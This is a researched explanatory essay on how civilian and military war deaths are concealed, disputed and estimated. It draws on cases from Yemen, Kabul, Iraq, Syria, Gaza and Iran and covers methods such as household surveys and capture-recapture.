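American cruise missiles hit the settlement of al-Majalah in Yemen in December 2009. A parliamentary inquiry found that they had killed 41 civilians, about half of them children. Yemen's government claimed that its own forces had attacked a training camp, and a leaked American cable later showed that the president had promised to keep up the story. The journalist Abdulelah Haider Shaye visited the site and reported that the missiles were American. In 2011, a Yemeni court sentenced him to five years in prison for links to al Qaeda,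 a charge that press-freedom groups rejected. President Obama expressed concern when Yemen prepared to release him early.

In both countries, as after the strike that killed Nek Mohammed in 2004, the local government helped to hide the attacker's identity.

### The Kabul strike of August 29, 2021

Reporters could reach the site of the Kabul strike almost immediately, and this changed the outcome. The United States was evacuating Afghanistan, and three days earlier a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. The military expected another attack. A drone crew tracked a white Toyota for about eight hours, then fired a missile at it in a residential courtyard.

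Officials first said that the strike had eliminated an imminent threat to the airport and that they had no indication of civilian casualties. Hours later the military acknowledged reports of civilian deaths but suggested that explosives in the car might have caused them. On September 1 General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, called the strike "righteous".

On September 10 The New York Times published a video investigation that identified the driver as Zemari Ahmadi, an employee of an American aid group. Its reporters had visited the courtyard, interviewed relatives and colleagues, and collected security-camera footage from Ahmadi's office. They could then offer an innocent explanation for almost everything that had looked suspicious from above:

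| The military's account | What reporters found |
|---|---|
| The driver visited a suspected Islamic State safe house | Ahmadi had stopped at his boss's home to collect a laptop |
| Men loaded heavy packages that could be explosives | They were loading containers of water |
| A large second explosion followed the missile | Nearby walls were standing, and a gate had only a dent |
| The strike had stopped a bomber | It had killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children |

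On September 17 the general in charge of American forces in the region admitted the strike was a mistake. A review by the Air Force inspector general, which The New Arab mentions, found no violation of the law. It attributed the mistake to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes. Once they suspected the car, the crew saw ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* notes that the government kept the report classified.

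The New York Times obtained parts of the investigation through a lawsuit and reported in January 2023 that analysts watching the video had warned of possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike. Within about three hours, they had concluded that at least three children were dead. General Milley still called the strike righteous three days later. The drone's video had therefore given the military useful witnesses, but the public learned what they knew long after reporters had independently established the facts.

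Few strikes leave such good evidence. Kabul was a capital city with foreign reporters in it, Ahmadi worked for Americans who could vouch for him, and his office had cameras. Without these sources, the official account that the strike had foiled a car bomb might never have changed.

### What video did not reveal in Iraq and Syria

The journalist Azmat Khan carried out the investigation that prompted the complaints about Hale. Her findings suggest that mistakes like those in Kabul were common. President Obama had called the war against Islamic State "the most precise air campaign in history", in a speech replayed by Democracy Now! (2021). Khan checked that claim against the military's records and the places it had bombed.

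According to *The Civilian Casualty Files*, The New York Times obtained the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties between September 2014 and January 2018 through requests beginning in March 2017 and then through lawsuits. Khan and her colleagues also visited more than 100 casualty sites, where they used eyewitness accounts, hospital records, death certificates and tombstones, according to the Overseas Press Club of America's *The Roy Rowan Award 2021*.

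The Press Democrat's *Hidden Pentagon records reveal patterns of failure in deadly airstrikes*, a reprint of her main article, begins with a raid on Tokhar in northern Syria in July 2016. Special Operations forces bombed houses where farming families were sheltering from the fighting, and killed more than 120 villagers. The forces thought they were bombing three Islamic State staging areas and reported killing 85 fighters. In Mosul the following year, an American plane struck a car carrying a man, his wife and their two children. The military had mistaken it for a car bomb.

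In each case the weapon hit the place or vehicle the military had chosen, but the military was wrong about who was there. A more accurate missile would have killed the same people. *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, identifies confirmation bias, as in Kabul, and ignorance of daily life as two common causes of these mistakes. Planners predicted where civilians would be without allowing for Ramadan, the midday heat, or orders from Islamic State fighters to move. If everyone has gone indoors at noon, a street can look free of civilians on video.

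The military also often reviewed its mistakes from a distance. Across the 1,311 assessments, investigators recorded visiting the site of a strike only once. They relied mainly on the military's own video and strike logs, so they were likely to miss anyone the camera had missed before the strike. Reviewers dismissed some reports after confusing one village with another of a similar name. The newspaper also found hundreds of civilian deaths that were not in the files, according to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*.

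Khan went largely to places where someone had reported civilian deaths, so her work cannot establish how often American air strikes in general went wrong. But it does show that an absence of civilians on video is weak evidence that none were there. According to New America's *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), military officials admitted that they had never analyzed the assessments together to look for patterns of failure.

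### Closed borders and press rules

Khan's method requires reporting on the ground. Since October 7, 2023, Israel has barred foreign reporters from Gaza except on trips with an army escort. The Foreign Press Association's lawyer told Israel's Supreme Court that only eight of the association's journalists had joined such a trip by October 2025 (Committee to Protect Journalists, 2025). The escort decides where reporters go and whom they can question, so these trips are a poor way to check the army's account of a strike.

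The association has been challenging the ban in court for more than two years. By April 2026 the court had postponed a hearing 11 times, according to Oren Persico (2026) of the Israeli media magazine The Seventh Eye. In October, a year after the ceasefire agreement, the government again argued that letting reporters in alone was too dangerous (The Jerusalem Post, *Foreign journalists still cannot enter Gaza without military escort, Israel says*). The government offered the judges a classified explanation. The danger is real, but the association points out that international aid workers now enter and move around Gaza. Reporters let in later also can't fully recover what they would have seen at the time.

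Palestinian journalists have kept reporting from inside Gaza, although CPJ (2025) counted 197 Palestinian journalists and media workers killed by Israel in two years. Israel has accused some of them of belonging to Hamas, and people who believe such accusations can dismiss the reporting too. The reporting would be harder to dismiss if foreign journalists worked beside them.

Reporters at the Pentagon rarely see a strike, but they talk to people who have watched the video or read the assessment. In October 2025 the Pentagon said it could revoke the passes of journalists who asked unauthorized personnel for classified, and in some cases unclassified, information. Singh (2026) reports in *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists* that only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to acknowledge the policy. Reporters who refused gave up their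 passes.

In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that key parts of the policy were unlawful (Kunzelman, 2026, *Judge sides with New York Times in challenge to Pentagon policy*). Three days later the Pentagon announced that it was closing the corridor where reporters had worked for decades (Cooper, 2026, *Pentagon will remove media offices*). It also began to require escorts for journalists inside the building. The judge blocked the escort rule in June, but an appeals court let it stand in July while the case continues. In August a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a bill to restore access (Raw Story, 2026, *‘Not wise’: Republican breaks ranks to fight Pentagon press crackdown*).

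Columbia Journalism Review's *Throwing Them Out* argued in June that the administration's attempts to muzzle national security reporting were not working. Reporters have continued to publish stories that embarrass the Pentagon, and a determined source can still phone them. The rules are more likely to discourage casual hallway conversations in which an officer mentions that a strike went wrong, and nobody can count the stories lost as a result.

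### Blackouts and withheld satellite images

In Iran, the government under attack silenced many witnesses. It cut off most internet access for several days in June 2025, during a war with Israel. In early 2026, after an uprising, it blocked most Western media and imposed a near-total communications blackout. By May, the blackout was the longest in history, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). People could still see the strikes, but many could not send videos or answer reporters' questions. A blackout also lets a government choose which of its civilian dead the outside world sees.

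Investigators turned to satellite images, particularly those from Planet Labs, an American company that photographs most of the Earth's land once a day. The images helped reporters find that the United States had probably hit a school in Minab on the first day of the war. On March 6 Planet delayed new images of the Gulf by four days. On March 11 it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. On April 4 it indefinitely stopped regular releases of images taken since March 8, because the US government had asked satellite companies to withhold them (Shakil, 2026). Planet still considered releasing individual images when doing so was in the public interest.

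Planet said Iran might use fresh images to attack allied soldiers and civilians. Sam Lair, a researcher quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, accepted this concern but thought a two-week delay would be enough to address it. He suspected the real reason was embarrassment over what the images had revealed. The government has not given its reasons, so his suspicion remains a guess. But the danger Planet described fades as images get older, so it is a weak reason for an indefinite hold.

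American law lets the government order satellite companies to withhold images for national security, but the government has never formally used that power. In October 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. In 2026 the government asked for images to be withheld voluntarily. Both methods avoided a formal order that someone might have challenged.

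Investigators partly got around the restrictions by buying images from European and Asian companies and using radar data from a European satellite to map damage. The Washington Post compared images released by Iran with older Planet images and found damage to 217 structures at American military sites, many more than the public knew about. But these methods take time. The investigator Benjamin Strick told Columbia Journalism Review that independent checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours, while people are still arguing about what happened.

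Emily Tripp, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, worries that people with power will believe accounts of civilian harm only if expensive satellite images support them. A village family that can name its dead cannot afford such images to prove that a missile killed them.

### When anyone can call a video fake

Videos that people at the scene post online can fill some of these gaps, but AI has made such videos easier to fabricate. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most popular fake videos had together drawn more than 100 million views. Some fakes showed real events. When Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran that month, killing dozens of people, news organizations and Israel's foreign minister shared a clip of its gate exploding. Experts later judged that the clip was probably AI-generated. Someone who learned only that the video was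 fake might wrongly conclude that the attack never happened.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that fakes give people who want to deny real evidence. After the United States released its video of the boat attack in September 2025, Venezuela's communications minister suggested that the video was AI-generated. Reuters found no sign of manipulation in its initial checks, and the attack was real. The same day, Trump dismissed a video of something falling from a White House window as probably AI, although his staff had already confirmed it was genuine. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

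How well such denials work is uncertain. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain some support by falsely calling a true scandal misinformation. This worked when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. They collected the data before convincing AI video became widely available, so false denials of video evidence may work better now. The scandals also involved politicians' own words, whereas viewers of a distant air strike have no familiar face or voice to recognize.

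Investigators can still show that a video is real by matching its buildings to satellite images, comparing it with footage from other angles, and finding the person who filmed it. Each check needs something that governments restricted in 2025 and 2026. If a city is blacked out, no recent satellite image is available, and reporters are not allowed in to find the witness, a genuine video may be impossible to tell from a good fake.

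## Why counts of civilian deaths disagree

Careful counts of a war's dead can differ widely, even when witnesses have reported many of the deaths. Estimates of violent deaths in Iraq between the American invasion of March 2003 and the middle of 2006 range from 62,000 to 670,000. Mistakes account for part of that gap. In other disputes, some people count everyone who died violently, while others count only civilians, or only the civilians who died in one country's air strikes.

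### Incident counts

An incident count is a death toll that researchers compile by adding up individually documented events. Iraq Body Count, a project that has recorded violent civilian deaths since the invasion, works mainly from news stories. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* (Spagat, 2024) explains that the project also uses information from morgues, hospitals, aid groups and the US military. When the Baghdad morgue gives only a monthly total, the project subtracts the deaths it has already documented in the city that month and adds the rest, to avoid counting anyone twice.

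Incident counts are usually too low because they leave out deaths that nobody reports. They are more likely to miss a single body beside a rural road than the victims of a car bomb in a market. A count can also be too high if a source exaggerates, or if two reports of one strike give different dates or village names and the strike is counted twice. Publishing victims' names lets other people check them. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives 157 identified dead at a school in Minab, Iran, as the bottom of its range.

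People who compile these records know that a single figure doesn't show how uncertain the count is. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) asked coders at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that records deaths in conflicts worldwide, how many people might actually have died in an event for which their database lists, for example, 13 deaths.

### Household surveys

A survey can find deaths that no newspaper or hospital recorded. Researchers choose neighborhoods or villages at random, choose households within each cluster, and ask who has died and how. They then scale up the answers. Suppose a country has 400,000 households and interviewers visit 2,000, so each represents 200. If those households report 300 violent deaths, the estimate is 60,000.

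The scaling also magnifies errors. War deaths are concentrated in a few places, so one badly hit neighborhood can change the result. In the invented country, a cluster with 30 deaths adds 6,000 to the national total. Visiting many clusters reduces this problem more than interviewing extra households in each cluster.

Survey estimates can be too high if interviewers keep to busy streets, where bombs are more common, or if two surviving brothers in different tents both list their dead father. They can be too low if a strike kills a whole household and leaves nobody to interview, or if families hide the death of a fighter.

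Fear may also keep some families silent. For *Public perceptions of mortality studies in conflict-affected areas*, Mahgoub, Alshalah and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,455 people online from six countries, including Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Two-thirds said they would take part in a survey of deaths during a war, 13 percent said they would not, and the rest were unsure. Those who thought such surveys were harmful worried about retaliation and political manipulation. The respondents were mostly young graduates who use social media, so the refusal rate in a bombed village could be different.

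### Overlapping lists

Statisticians can also estimate how many deaths appear on no list. They use capture-recapture, a method from ecology in which researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch. For war deaths, two lists of names replace the two catches.

Suppose a hospital list has 600 names, a list of obituaries has 500, and 300 people appear on both. The hospital list therefore includes 300 of the 500 people with obituaries, or 60 percent. If those 500 are typical of all the dead, the hospital list also includes about 60 percent of all the dead, and 600 is 60 percent of 1,000. The general formula is

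N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where N is the estimated number of deaths, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of people on both. Here 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000. The two lists name 800 different people between them, so the formula implies that another 200 are on neither.

Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026) list four assumptions behind this formula in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*. The first is that both lists cover the same fixed group of people. The other three tend not to hold in war: everyone must have the same chance of getting onto a given list, being on one list must not change a person's chance of being on the other, and there must be no mistakes in matching names.

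The table shows what happens if 1,000 people really died and the lists still have 600 and 500 names, but being on one list makes a person more or less likely to be on the other.

| People on the hospital list are… | Names on both lists | Different people named | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| more likely to have an obituary | 400 | 700 | 750 |
| equally likely to have one | 300 | 800 | 1,000 |
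| less likely to have one | 250 | 850 | 1,200 |

With 400 names in common, the chance of having an obituary is 67 percent for people on the hospital list and 25 percent for everyone else. The large overlap makes the lists look nearly complete, so the estimate is too low. This could happen if families who collect a body from a hospital are more able to publish an obituary. The estimate is too high when families announce a death because the body is under rubble and never reached a hospital.

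Two lists of deaths can overlap more than the formula assumes even if neither list affects the other. Suppose 500 people die in a city where each list records 80 percent of deaths, and 500 die in a remote valley where each records 20 percent. Each list then has 500 names, 340 of them shared, and the formula gives 735 deaths instead of 1,000. It gives the correct 500 for each place when applied to the city and the valley separately. Researchers therefore try to take account of age, sex and place. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), which uses a related method for deaths at sea, warns that estimates will still be too low if the media only repeat other sources.

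Matching errors usually push the estimate the other way. If different spellings hide 30 of the 300 shared names, m falls to 270 and the estimate rises to 1,111. A third list lets researchers test whether any two lists depend on each other, but they still need assumptions. A person can be on or off three lists in eight combinations, and nobody can observe the people who are off all three. To account for them, Dulce Rubio and colleagues assume that the three lists have no interaction beyond that between pairs, which the data cannot confirm.

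### A military's own assessments

A military's count of civilian deaths usually starts with a report. Staff check the date and place against their log of strikes, look at any video, and decide whether to accept the report. The US-led coalition against Islamic State accepted one only if a coalition strike had "more likely than not" caused the casualties. In one release, CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, listed 106 reports as non-credible because it had too little information to meet that standard. "Non-credible" therefore included reports that reviewers could not settle as well as those they thought were false.

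Counting only the reports judged more likely than not to be true can badly distort a total, even if reviewers judge each case fairly. Suppose there are 100 reports of one death each, and each has a 40 percent chance of being true. About 40 people have probably died, but the official total is zero. If the chance were 60 percent, reviewers would accept all 100 reports and overstate the toll by about 40. In practice, the official total is usually too low because reviewers rely so heavily on aerial video.

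A military can also accept responsibility for civilian deaths without giving a number. CJTF-OIR's *Monthly Civilian Casualty Report*, from the coalition's headquarters, states that a June 2015 strike in Hawijah, Iraq, killed civilians but lists the number as unknown.

Military assessments still draw on information that no outsider has. Only the military knows everywhere it fired, and its personnel sometimes report harm that no journalist or neighbor has published. According to Airwars' *Interim better practice recommendations* (2019), such self-reporting led to more of the coalition's accepted cases than any other source, and Airwars was the second-largest source.

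### The argument over Iraq's dead

Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues published the most disputed survey of the war in the Lancet, a medical journal, in 2006. They estimated that about 655,000 more Iraqis had died than would have died without the invasion, a figure that includes non-violent deaths. Their interviewers visited 1,849 households in 47 clusters. The later Iraq Family Health Survey covered 9,345 households in 971 clusters and produced an estimate of 151,000 violent deaths over almost the same period.

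Michael Spagat, an economist at Royal Holloway in London, recalculated the survey figures using the same population series. He also added combatants to Iraq Body Count's civilian total so that it covered the same people as the surveys. These are his figures for violent deaths up to June or July 2006:

| Source | Central figure | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 university survey, deaths with certificates only | 62,000 | 35,000–94,000 |
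| 2013 university survey, deaths of siblings | 71,000 | 50,000–95,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey, without adjustments | 73,000 | – |
| Iraq Body Count plus combatants | 77,000 | – |
| 2013 university survey, all household deaths | 110,000 | 67,000–160,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey, as adjusted | 150,000 | 110,000–230,000 |
| 2006 Lancet survey | 670,000 | 440,000–930,000 |

Critics of the 2006 survey said its interviewers had started from main streets, which were probably more violent than average. Twenty-four of the deaths in one cluster happened in July 2006, after the period the survey was supposed to cover. They added about 50,000 deaths to the estimate, since each represented roughly 2,000. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham for refusing to disclose essential facts about the methods. Spagat also cites evidence that somebody fabricated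 data.

Burnham's team replied that interviewers had also covered side streets, and that families had produced death certificates for most of the deaths they reported. Iraq Body Count answered that, if so, Iraqi officials must have issued about half a million certificates without recording them. Defenders of the high estimate could also argue that people may have concealed deaths from the Iraq Family Health Survey because government ministries ran it. That is plausible, but doubling the survey's published estimate would still give less than half of 670,000.

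The family health survey's figure of 151,000 depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. According to *Iraq War mortality estimates*, interviewers could not safely visit 115 clusters, so the researchers filled the gap using ratios from Iraq Body Count. The survey is therefore not a fully independent check on Iraq Body Count. The researchers also multiplied the result by more than 1.6 because they believed households had left out deaths. Spagat calculates that the two adjustments together roughly doubled the estimate.

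Spagat has a stake in this argument, because he was an early critic of the 2006 Lancet survey and has written papers with Iraq Body Count's founders. But three other surveys by different teams gave much lower figures for overlapping periods, so his conclusion that the Lancet survey's estimate was far too high does not depend on trusting him. Iraq Body Count's good performance is more surprising, and may not carry over to places with fewer reporters.

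### American drone strikes

In July 2016 the Obama administration published its own death totals for strikes outside the main war zones since 2009. It counted roughly 2,400 people killed in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya, including 64 to 116 non-combatants, according to The Intercept (2016). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British organization that tracked the strikes incident by incident, had recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths. New America, a Washington think tank, used stricter rules than the Bureau and arrived at a figure between the government's and the Bureau's.

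Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations combined outside estimates, including those of the Bureau and New America, for a slightly longer period and arrived at 474 civilian and 4,189 militant deaths. The government and Zenko disagreed about the total as well as about who was a civilian. Civilians made up about 10 percent of the deaths in Zenko's count but only 3 to 5 percent in the government's. Applying Zenko's percentage to the government's total gives roughly 250 civilian deaths, so classifying more of the dead as civilians would have closed only part of the gap.

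Officials said they had intelligence that outsiders lacked, and denied automatically treating every man of military age as a combatant. Outside groups relied on news stories, so their civilian counts could be too low if they accepted officials' word that the dead were militants, or too high if they believed false claims by armed groups. The government released only totals, not a list of strikes, so nobody could compare its account of a particular strike with an outside group's.

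### The coalition and Airwars

The coalition in Iraq and Syria published dates and places for the reports it reviewed, which makes its disagreement with Airwars easier to trace. It has accepted 1,475 civilian deaths. Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* estimates between 8,264 and 13,360, so the coalition has acknowledged less than a fifth of even the lower figure. Airwars sorts local reports by the strength of the evidence:

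| Grade | What it means | Civilian deaths reported |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | The coalition accepted responsibility, or at least two credible sources reported the harm and a strike probably took place nearby | 8,264–13,360 |
| Weak | Only one source | 2,397–2,821 |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible | 7,879–12,584 |
| Discounted | Further checking pointed to another cause, or the dead were fighters | 693–1,076 |

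Airwars includes only reports with its top grade in its estimate. It can grade a report as fair without proof that a coalition bomb killed the people named, and two sources may have repeated the same rumor. But it leaves out all the contested reports, which involve nearly as many deaths as the estimate itself, and coalition strikes probably caused some of those deaths.

Airwars later took 70 incidents on which the coalition had asked it for more details and matched them to the military's declassified assessments. The coalition had accepted only three, Responsible Statecraft (2022) reported. This rate is weak evidence about the coalition's reviews as a whole, because the coalition probably asked for help with cases it was finding hard to settle. But acceptance was still rare years later. Responsible Statecraft's *US quietly releases new report on civilian casualties* (2022) describes a review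 of 68 cases, of which the coalition accepted ten, rejected 53 and found five to be duplicates.

Countries in the coalition also reached different totals for the same battles. By September 2018, Airwars thought coalition actions had probably killed 2,600 or more civilians in Mosul and Raqqa. The coalition acknowledged just under 400 deaths, and Britain acknowledged none from its own strikes, according to Airwars (2018).

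Official figures can also look implausible when compared with one another. Zenko calculated in 2016 that, by the government's own numbers, American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were over 20 times as likely to kill civilians as those in Iraq and Syria. This is more likely because the coalition missed deaths in Iraq and Syria than because the CIA, which carried out many of the other strikes, was less careful than the military. Bombing a crowded city should be more dangerous to civilians than hitting a remote camp, and The New York Times later found uncounted deaths when it visited coalition strike sites. The true toll in Iraq and Syria is probably much closer to Airwars' estimate than to the coalition's.

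### Gaza

Early in the war that began in October 2023, Gaza's Health Ministry counted bodies through a network of about 36 hospitals. As the fighting damaged hospitals, it also began accepting reports from families through an online form. Its seventh list of identified dead, covering the first year, had 40,716 names. By November 26, 2026, its total for the whole war had reached 74,772, according to Anadolu's *19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Israeli attacks on Gaza despite ceasefire*.

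Israel argued that the figures were untrustworthy because Hamas ran the ministry. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies of the lists that found no systematic inflation.

Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many deaths Gaza's health ministry had missed. They measured the overlap between the ministry's hospital lists, its online survey and obituaries on social media, then averaged the estimates from several models of how the lists might depend on one another. They estimated that 64,260 people had died from injuries by June 30, 2024, and that the ministry had missed 41 percent of these deaths.

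Dulce Rubio and colleagues reanalyzed the same kind of data but handled missing details, such as ages, differently. They estimated 59,441 deaths, 26 percent more than official statistics. The two studies' estimates differ by less than 8 percent, but their percentages make them look further apart. Rubio's percentage is an excess over an official count of about 47,000, while the other study's is a share of its estimated deaths and implies an official count of about 38,000.

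A household survey provides a check that does not use the ministry's records. Palestinian interviewers visited 2,000 households over seven days from December 30, 2024. *Gaza deaths in war's first 15 months higher than reported, study says* (Ayyub, 2026) reports that the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths, compared with the 49,000 the ministry had announced by then. They also estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths. The lead author, Spagat, had spent years arguing that the 2006 Iraq survey's estimate was too high, so he is hard to dismiss as someone who always favors large numbers.

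The Israeli demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the researcher Mark Zlochin have challenged this survey with some of the arguments that critics used against the Iraq survey. Eyal (2026), in *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*, reports that one of nine interviewing teams recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths but visited only a small fraction of the households. Location data suggested that interviewers stayed mostly on main roads and sometimes worked outside their assigned areas. DellaPergola and Zlochin also warn that relatives living apart may have reported the same death twice.

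These are serious objections, but the unusual team alone cannot explain why the survey's estimate exceeds the ministry's count. If each reported death carries roughly equal weight, removing all the deaths that team recorded while keeping its households in the sample would lower the estimate to about 56,000, which is still above the ministry's 49,000. Double counting or unrepresentative streets could have affected the other teams' results too, and nobody can calculate those effects from the team totals.

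| Source | Deaths counted | Estimate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaluddine and colleagues | Injuries, to June 30, 2024 | 64,260 | 55,298–78,525 |
| Dulce Rubio and colleagues | Injuries, to June 30, 2024 | 59,441 | 50,708–68,173 |
| Household survey | Violent deaths, to January 5, 2025 | 75,200 | 63,600–86,800 |
| Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues | Conflict deaths in Gaza, to the end of 2024 | 78,318 | 70,614–87,504 |

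Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues took their reporting rates from Jamaluddine and colleagues, so their estimate is not a separate measurement of the undercount, although they say that the close match between the last two figures validates both. The useful agreement is between the capture-recapture study and the household survey. Both found that the ministry had missed more than a third of the deaths, even though they are open to different errors, the first from how its lists overlap and the second from which homes its interviewers visited.

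By January 2026, even senior Israeli officers had reportedly told journalists that around 70,000 Gazans had died, not counting the missing. One officer added that the army was still working out how many of the dead were militants. Ayyub (2026) reports in *Israel military reported to accept death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza* that the army said the published details did not reflect its official data.

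### Who the dead were and who killed them

Sources that agree on the total number of dead can still disagree on how many were civilians. The lists from Gaza's health ministry give names, ages and sexes but do not distinguish civilians from fighters. Researchers therefore look at how many women, children and old people are among the dead, since few of them fight. *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios* reports that women and girls made up 15 percent of the dead in the Gaza war of 2008–09 and 43 percent in the first weeks of the war that began in 2023.

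The household survey found that women, children and older people accounted for 56 percent of violent deaths. If none of them were combatants, at least 56 percent of the dead were civilians. The share would be exactly 56 percent if every man of fighting age who died was a combatant, and 78 percent if half of them were. Age and sex can narrow the range, but finding the actual share requires evidence of whether each man was a combatant.

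The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argues that the ministry undercounted adult men and so distorted the picture of who was dying. The survey did not use the ministry's records and found roughly the same mix of ages and sexes, which is some evidence that the ministry's breakdown was right. But families who hide a fighter's death from officials might also hide it from an interviewer, so both sources could have missed the same men.

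A person can also be right about a death but wrong about who caused it. On October 17, 2023, Gaza's Health Ministry announced that an Israeli air strike had killed at least 500 people at Al Ahli hospital. The Bulwark's *Don't Trust the Gaza Health Ministry* recounts that videos and satellite images soon pointed to a failed rocket launched from Gaza. American intelligence agencies estimated that 100 to 300 people had died. The episode is a good reason to doubt immediate announcements about who fired a weapon, but it is weaker evidence against the lists of names that the ministry compiled later, which outsiders can check.

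Surveys can ask families who was responsible for a death, but the answers reflect what families believe. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* reports that households named someone responsible for about four-fifths of 72 violent deaths. A family caught between two armies may not know whose shell hit its house. Military logs could sometimes show who fired it, if investigators had access to them.

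### Disputed numbers and public belief

There is little direct evidence about how disputed death tolls affect what people believe. The February 2007 poll in which Americans came close to the correct number of American deaths in Iraq also asked about Iraqi civilians. The median guess was 9,890, when Iraq Body Count had recorded more than 50,000. The dispute over the Lancet survey, published four months earlier, had evidently not led most Americans to think the toll was in the hundreds of thousands. But they may have guessed low because they heard less about Iraqi deaths than American ones, which would have happened without any dispute.

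The closest experiment concerns legal labels instead of death tolls. Krebs (2020) analyzes a 2017 survey experiment with 2,000 Jewish Israelis and argues that describing contested wartime actions in legal terms provokes anger and denial. People who react that way to an accusation might also choose the lowest available death toll, but the experiment did not test this.

Officials behave as if disagreement over death counts is useful to them. In May 2024 the United Nations limited its figures for women and children killed in Gaza to people whom the health ministry there had fully identified. Those figures fell by about half, while the overall toll stayed the same. Israel's foreign minister, Israel Katz, called this "the miraculous resurrection of the dead in Gaza", according to PolitiFact.

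British ministers responded more quietly to the 2006 Iraq survey. *Counting the dead and making the dead count* quotes the Foreign Office minister Lord Triesman telling Parliament that there were "no comprehensive or reliable figures" for deaths since 2003. He noted that the survey's estimate was much higher than others and said the Iraqi government was best placed to monitor deaths. He did not identify any flaw in the survey or offer his own figure.

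## How military casualties are left out of official counts

Armed forces can count their own dead and wounded far more reliably than anyone can count civilians in a bombed city. Their published totals can still be incomplete because officials choose which people and injuries to include and when to release the figures. During the 2026 Iran war, the Pentagon changed the American casualty total many times, sometimes downward.

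### Dover, contractors and Al Asad

From 1991 to 2009, the American government generally barred the press from photographing soldiers' coffins as they arrived at Dover Air Force Base in Delaware. The ban began under President George H. W. Bush during the Gulf War, and officials said it protected families' privacy. Critics suspected it was a response to broadcasts in December 1989, when television networks showed Bush joking with reporters on one half of the screen while coffins from the invasion of Panama arrived on the other. In 2009 the Obama administration let each family decide whether to allow coverage. The ban kept coffins off television but did not affect the official count, because the Pentagon continued to publish the names of the dead.

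Contractors, by contrast, are missing from the military's count itself. They guard convoys, cook meals and repair equipment, often doing jobs that soldiers once did. The main public record of their deaths comes from insurance claims filed with the Labor Department, but employers may not file a claim for every foreign worker who dies. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2021 that about 8,000 contractors had died in America's wars since 2001, compared with about 7,000 service members. A government that replaces soldiers with contractors can therefore lower its official death toll without making the work safer. In the Iran war, three contractors based in the region had died by mid-September, according to an unnamed official cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran war fatality accounting by Pentagon may not be accurate*.

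Injuries are easier to miss than deaths. In January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Asad Air Base in Iraq in retaliation for an American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. President Trump said, "We suffered no casualties." The Pentagon then revised the number upward at least five times, eventually to 110 traumatic brain injuries, according to The Intercept's *We Called Out the Pentagon for Undercounting U.S. Casualties in Iran* (2026). The true number may be higher, because the Pentagon's inspector general later found that the military could not tell whether it was diagnosing everyone properly.

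Some of the delay was unavoidable, since the effects of a brain injury may take weeks to appear. But Alyssa Farah, a Pentagon spokesperson at the time, later said the White House had also asked for less frequent updates. According to The Intercept's *“Cover-Up” Unravels as Pentagon Admits Nearly 100 Injured in Iran Strikes*, she said the White House suggested reporting every ten days or two weeks, or "a wrap-up after the fact".

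### What the Pentagon's database includes

The official record of American losses is the Defense Casualty Analysis System (DCAS), a public database. According to the Department of War's *U.S. Casualties Suffered in Conflicts* (2021), a Pentagon data center maintains DCAS, mainly with information from the military services, and Congress, the president and the press use it. DCAS groups casualties by military operation, and the Pentagon called the Iran campaign Operation Epic Fury.

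The database includes deaths from accidents and illness, but it includes injuries only if hostile action caused them. Straight Arrow News' *The Iran war death toll is rising* reports that the Pentagon's definition of wounds covers blast concussions but not smoke inhalation from an accidental fire. On March 12 a fire broke out on the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, which was launching missions for the war, and medical staff treated more than 200 sailors who do not appear in the total.

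That fire accounts for most of the "hundreds" of casualties that The Intercept accused the Pentagon of leaving out. In June, The Intercept put the true number of dead and wounded at over 625, about 200 more than the official total of 426. The sailors were left out because of a general rule about injuries, though readers may reasonably want to know about them.

Counting casualties by operation creates another gap, because soldiers on a base that Iran attacks may formally belong to a different mission. Sergeant Devin Seibel died in a training accident in Erbil, Iraq, on May 31, while assigned to the campaign against Islamic State. Even two of the soldiers killed in an Iranian attack in July were supporting that campaign, according to the Pentagon's announcement.

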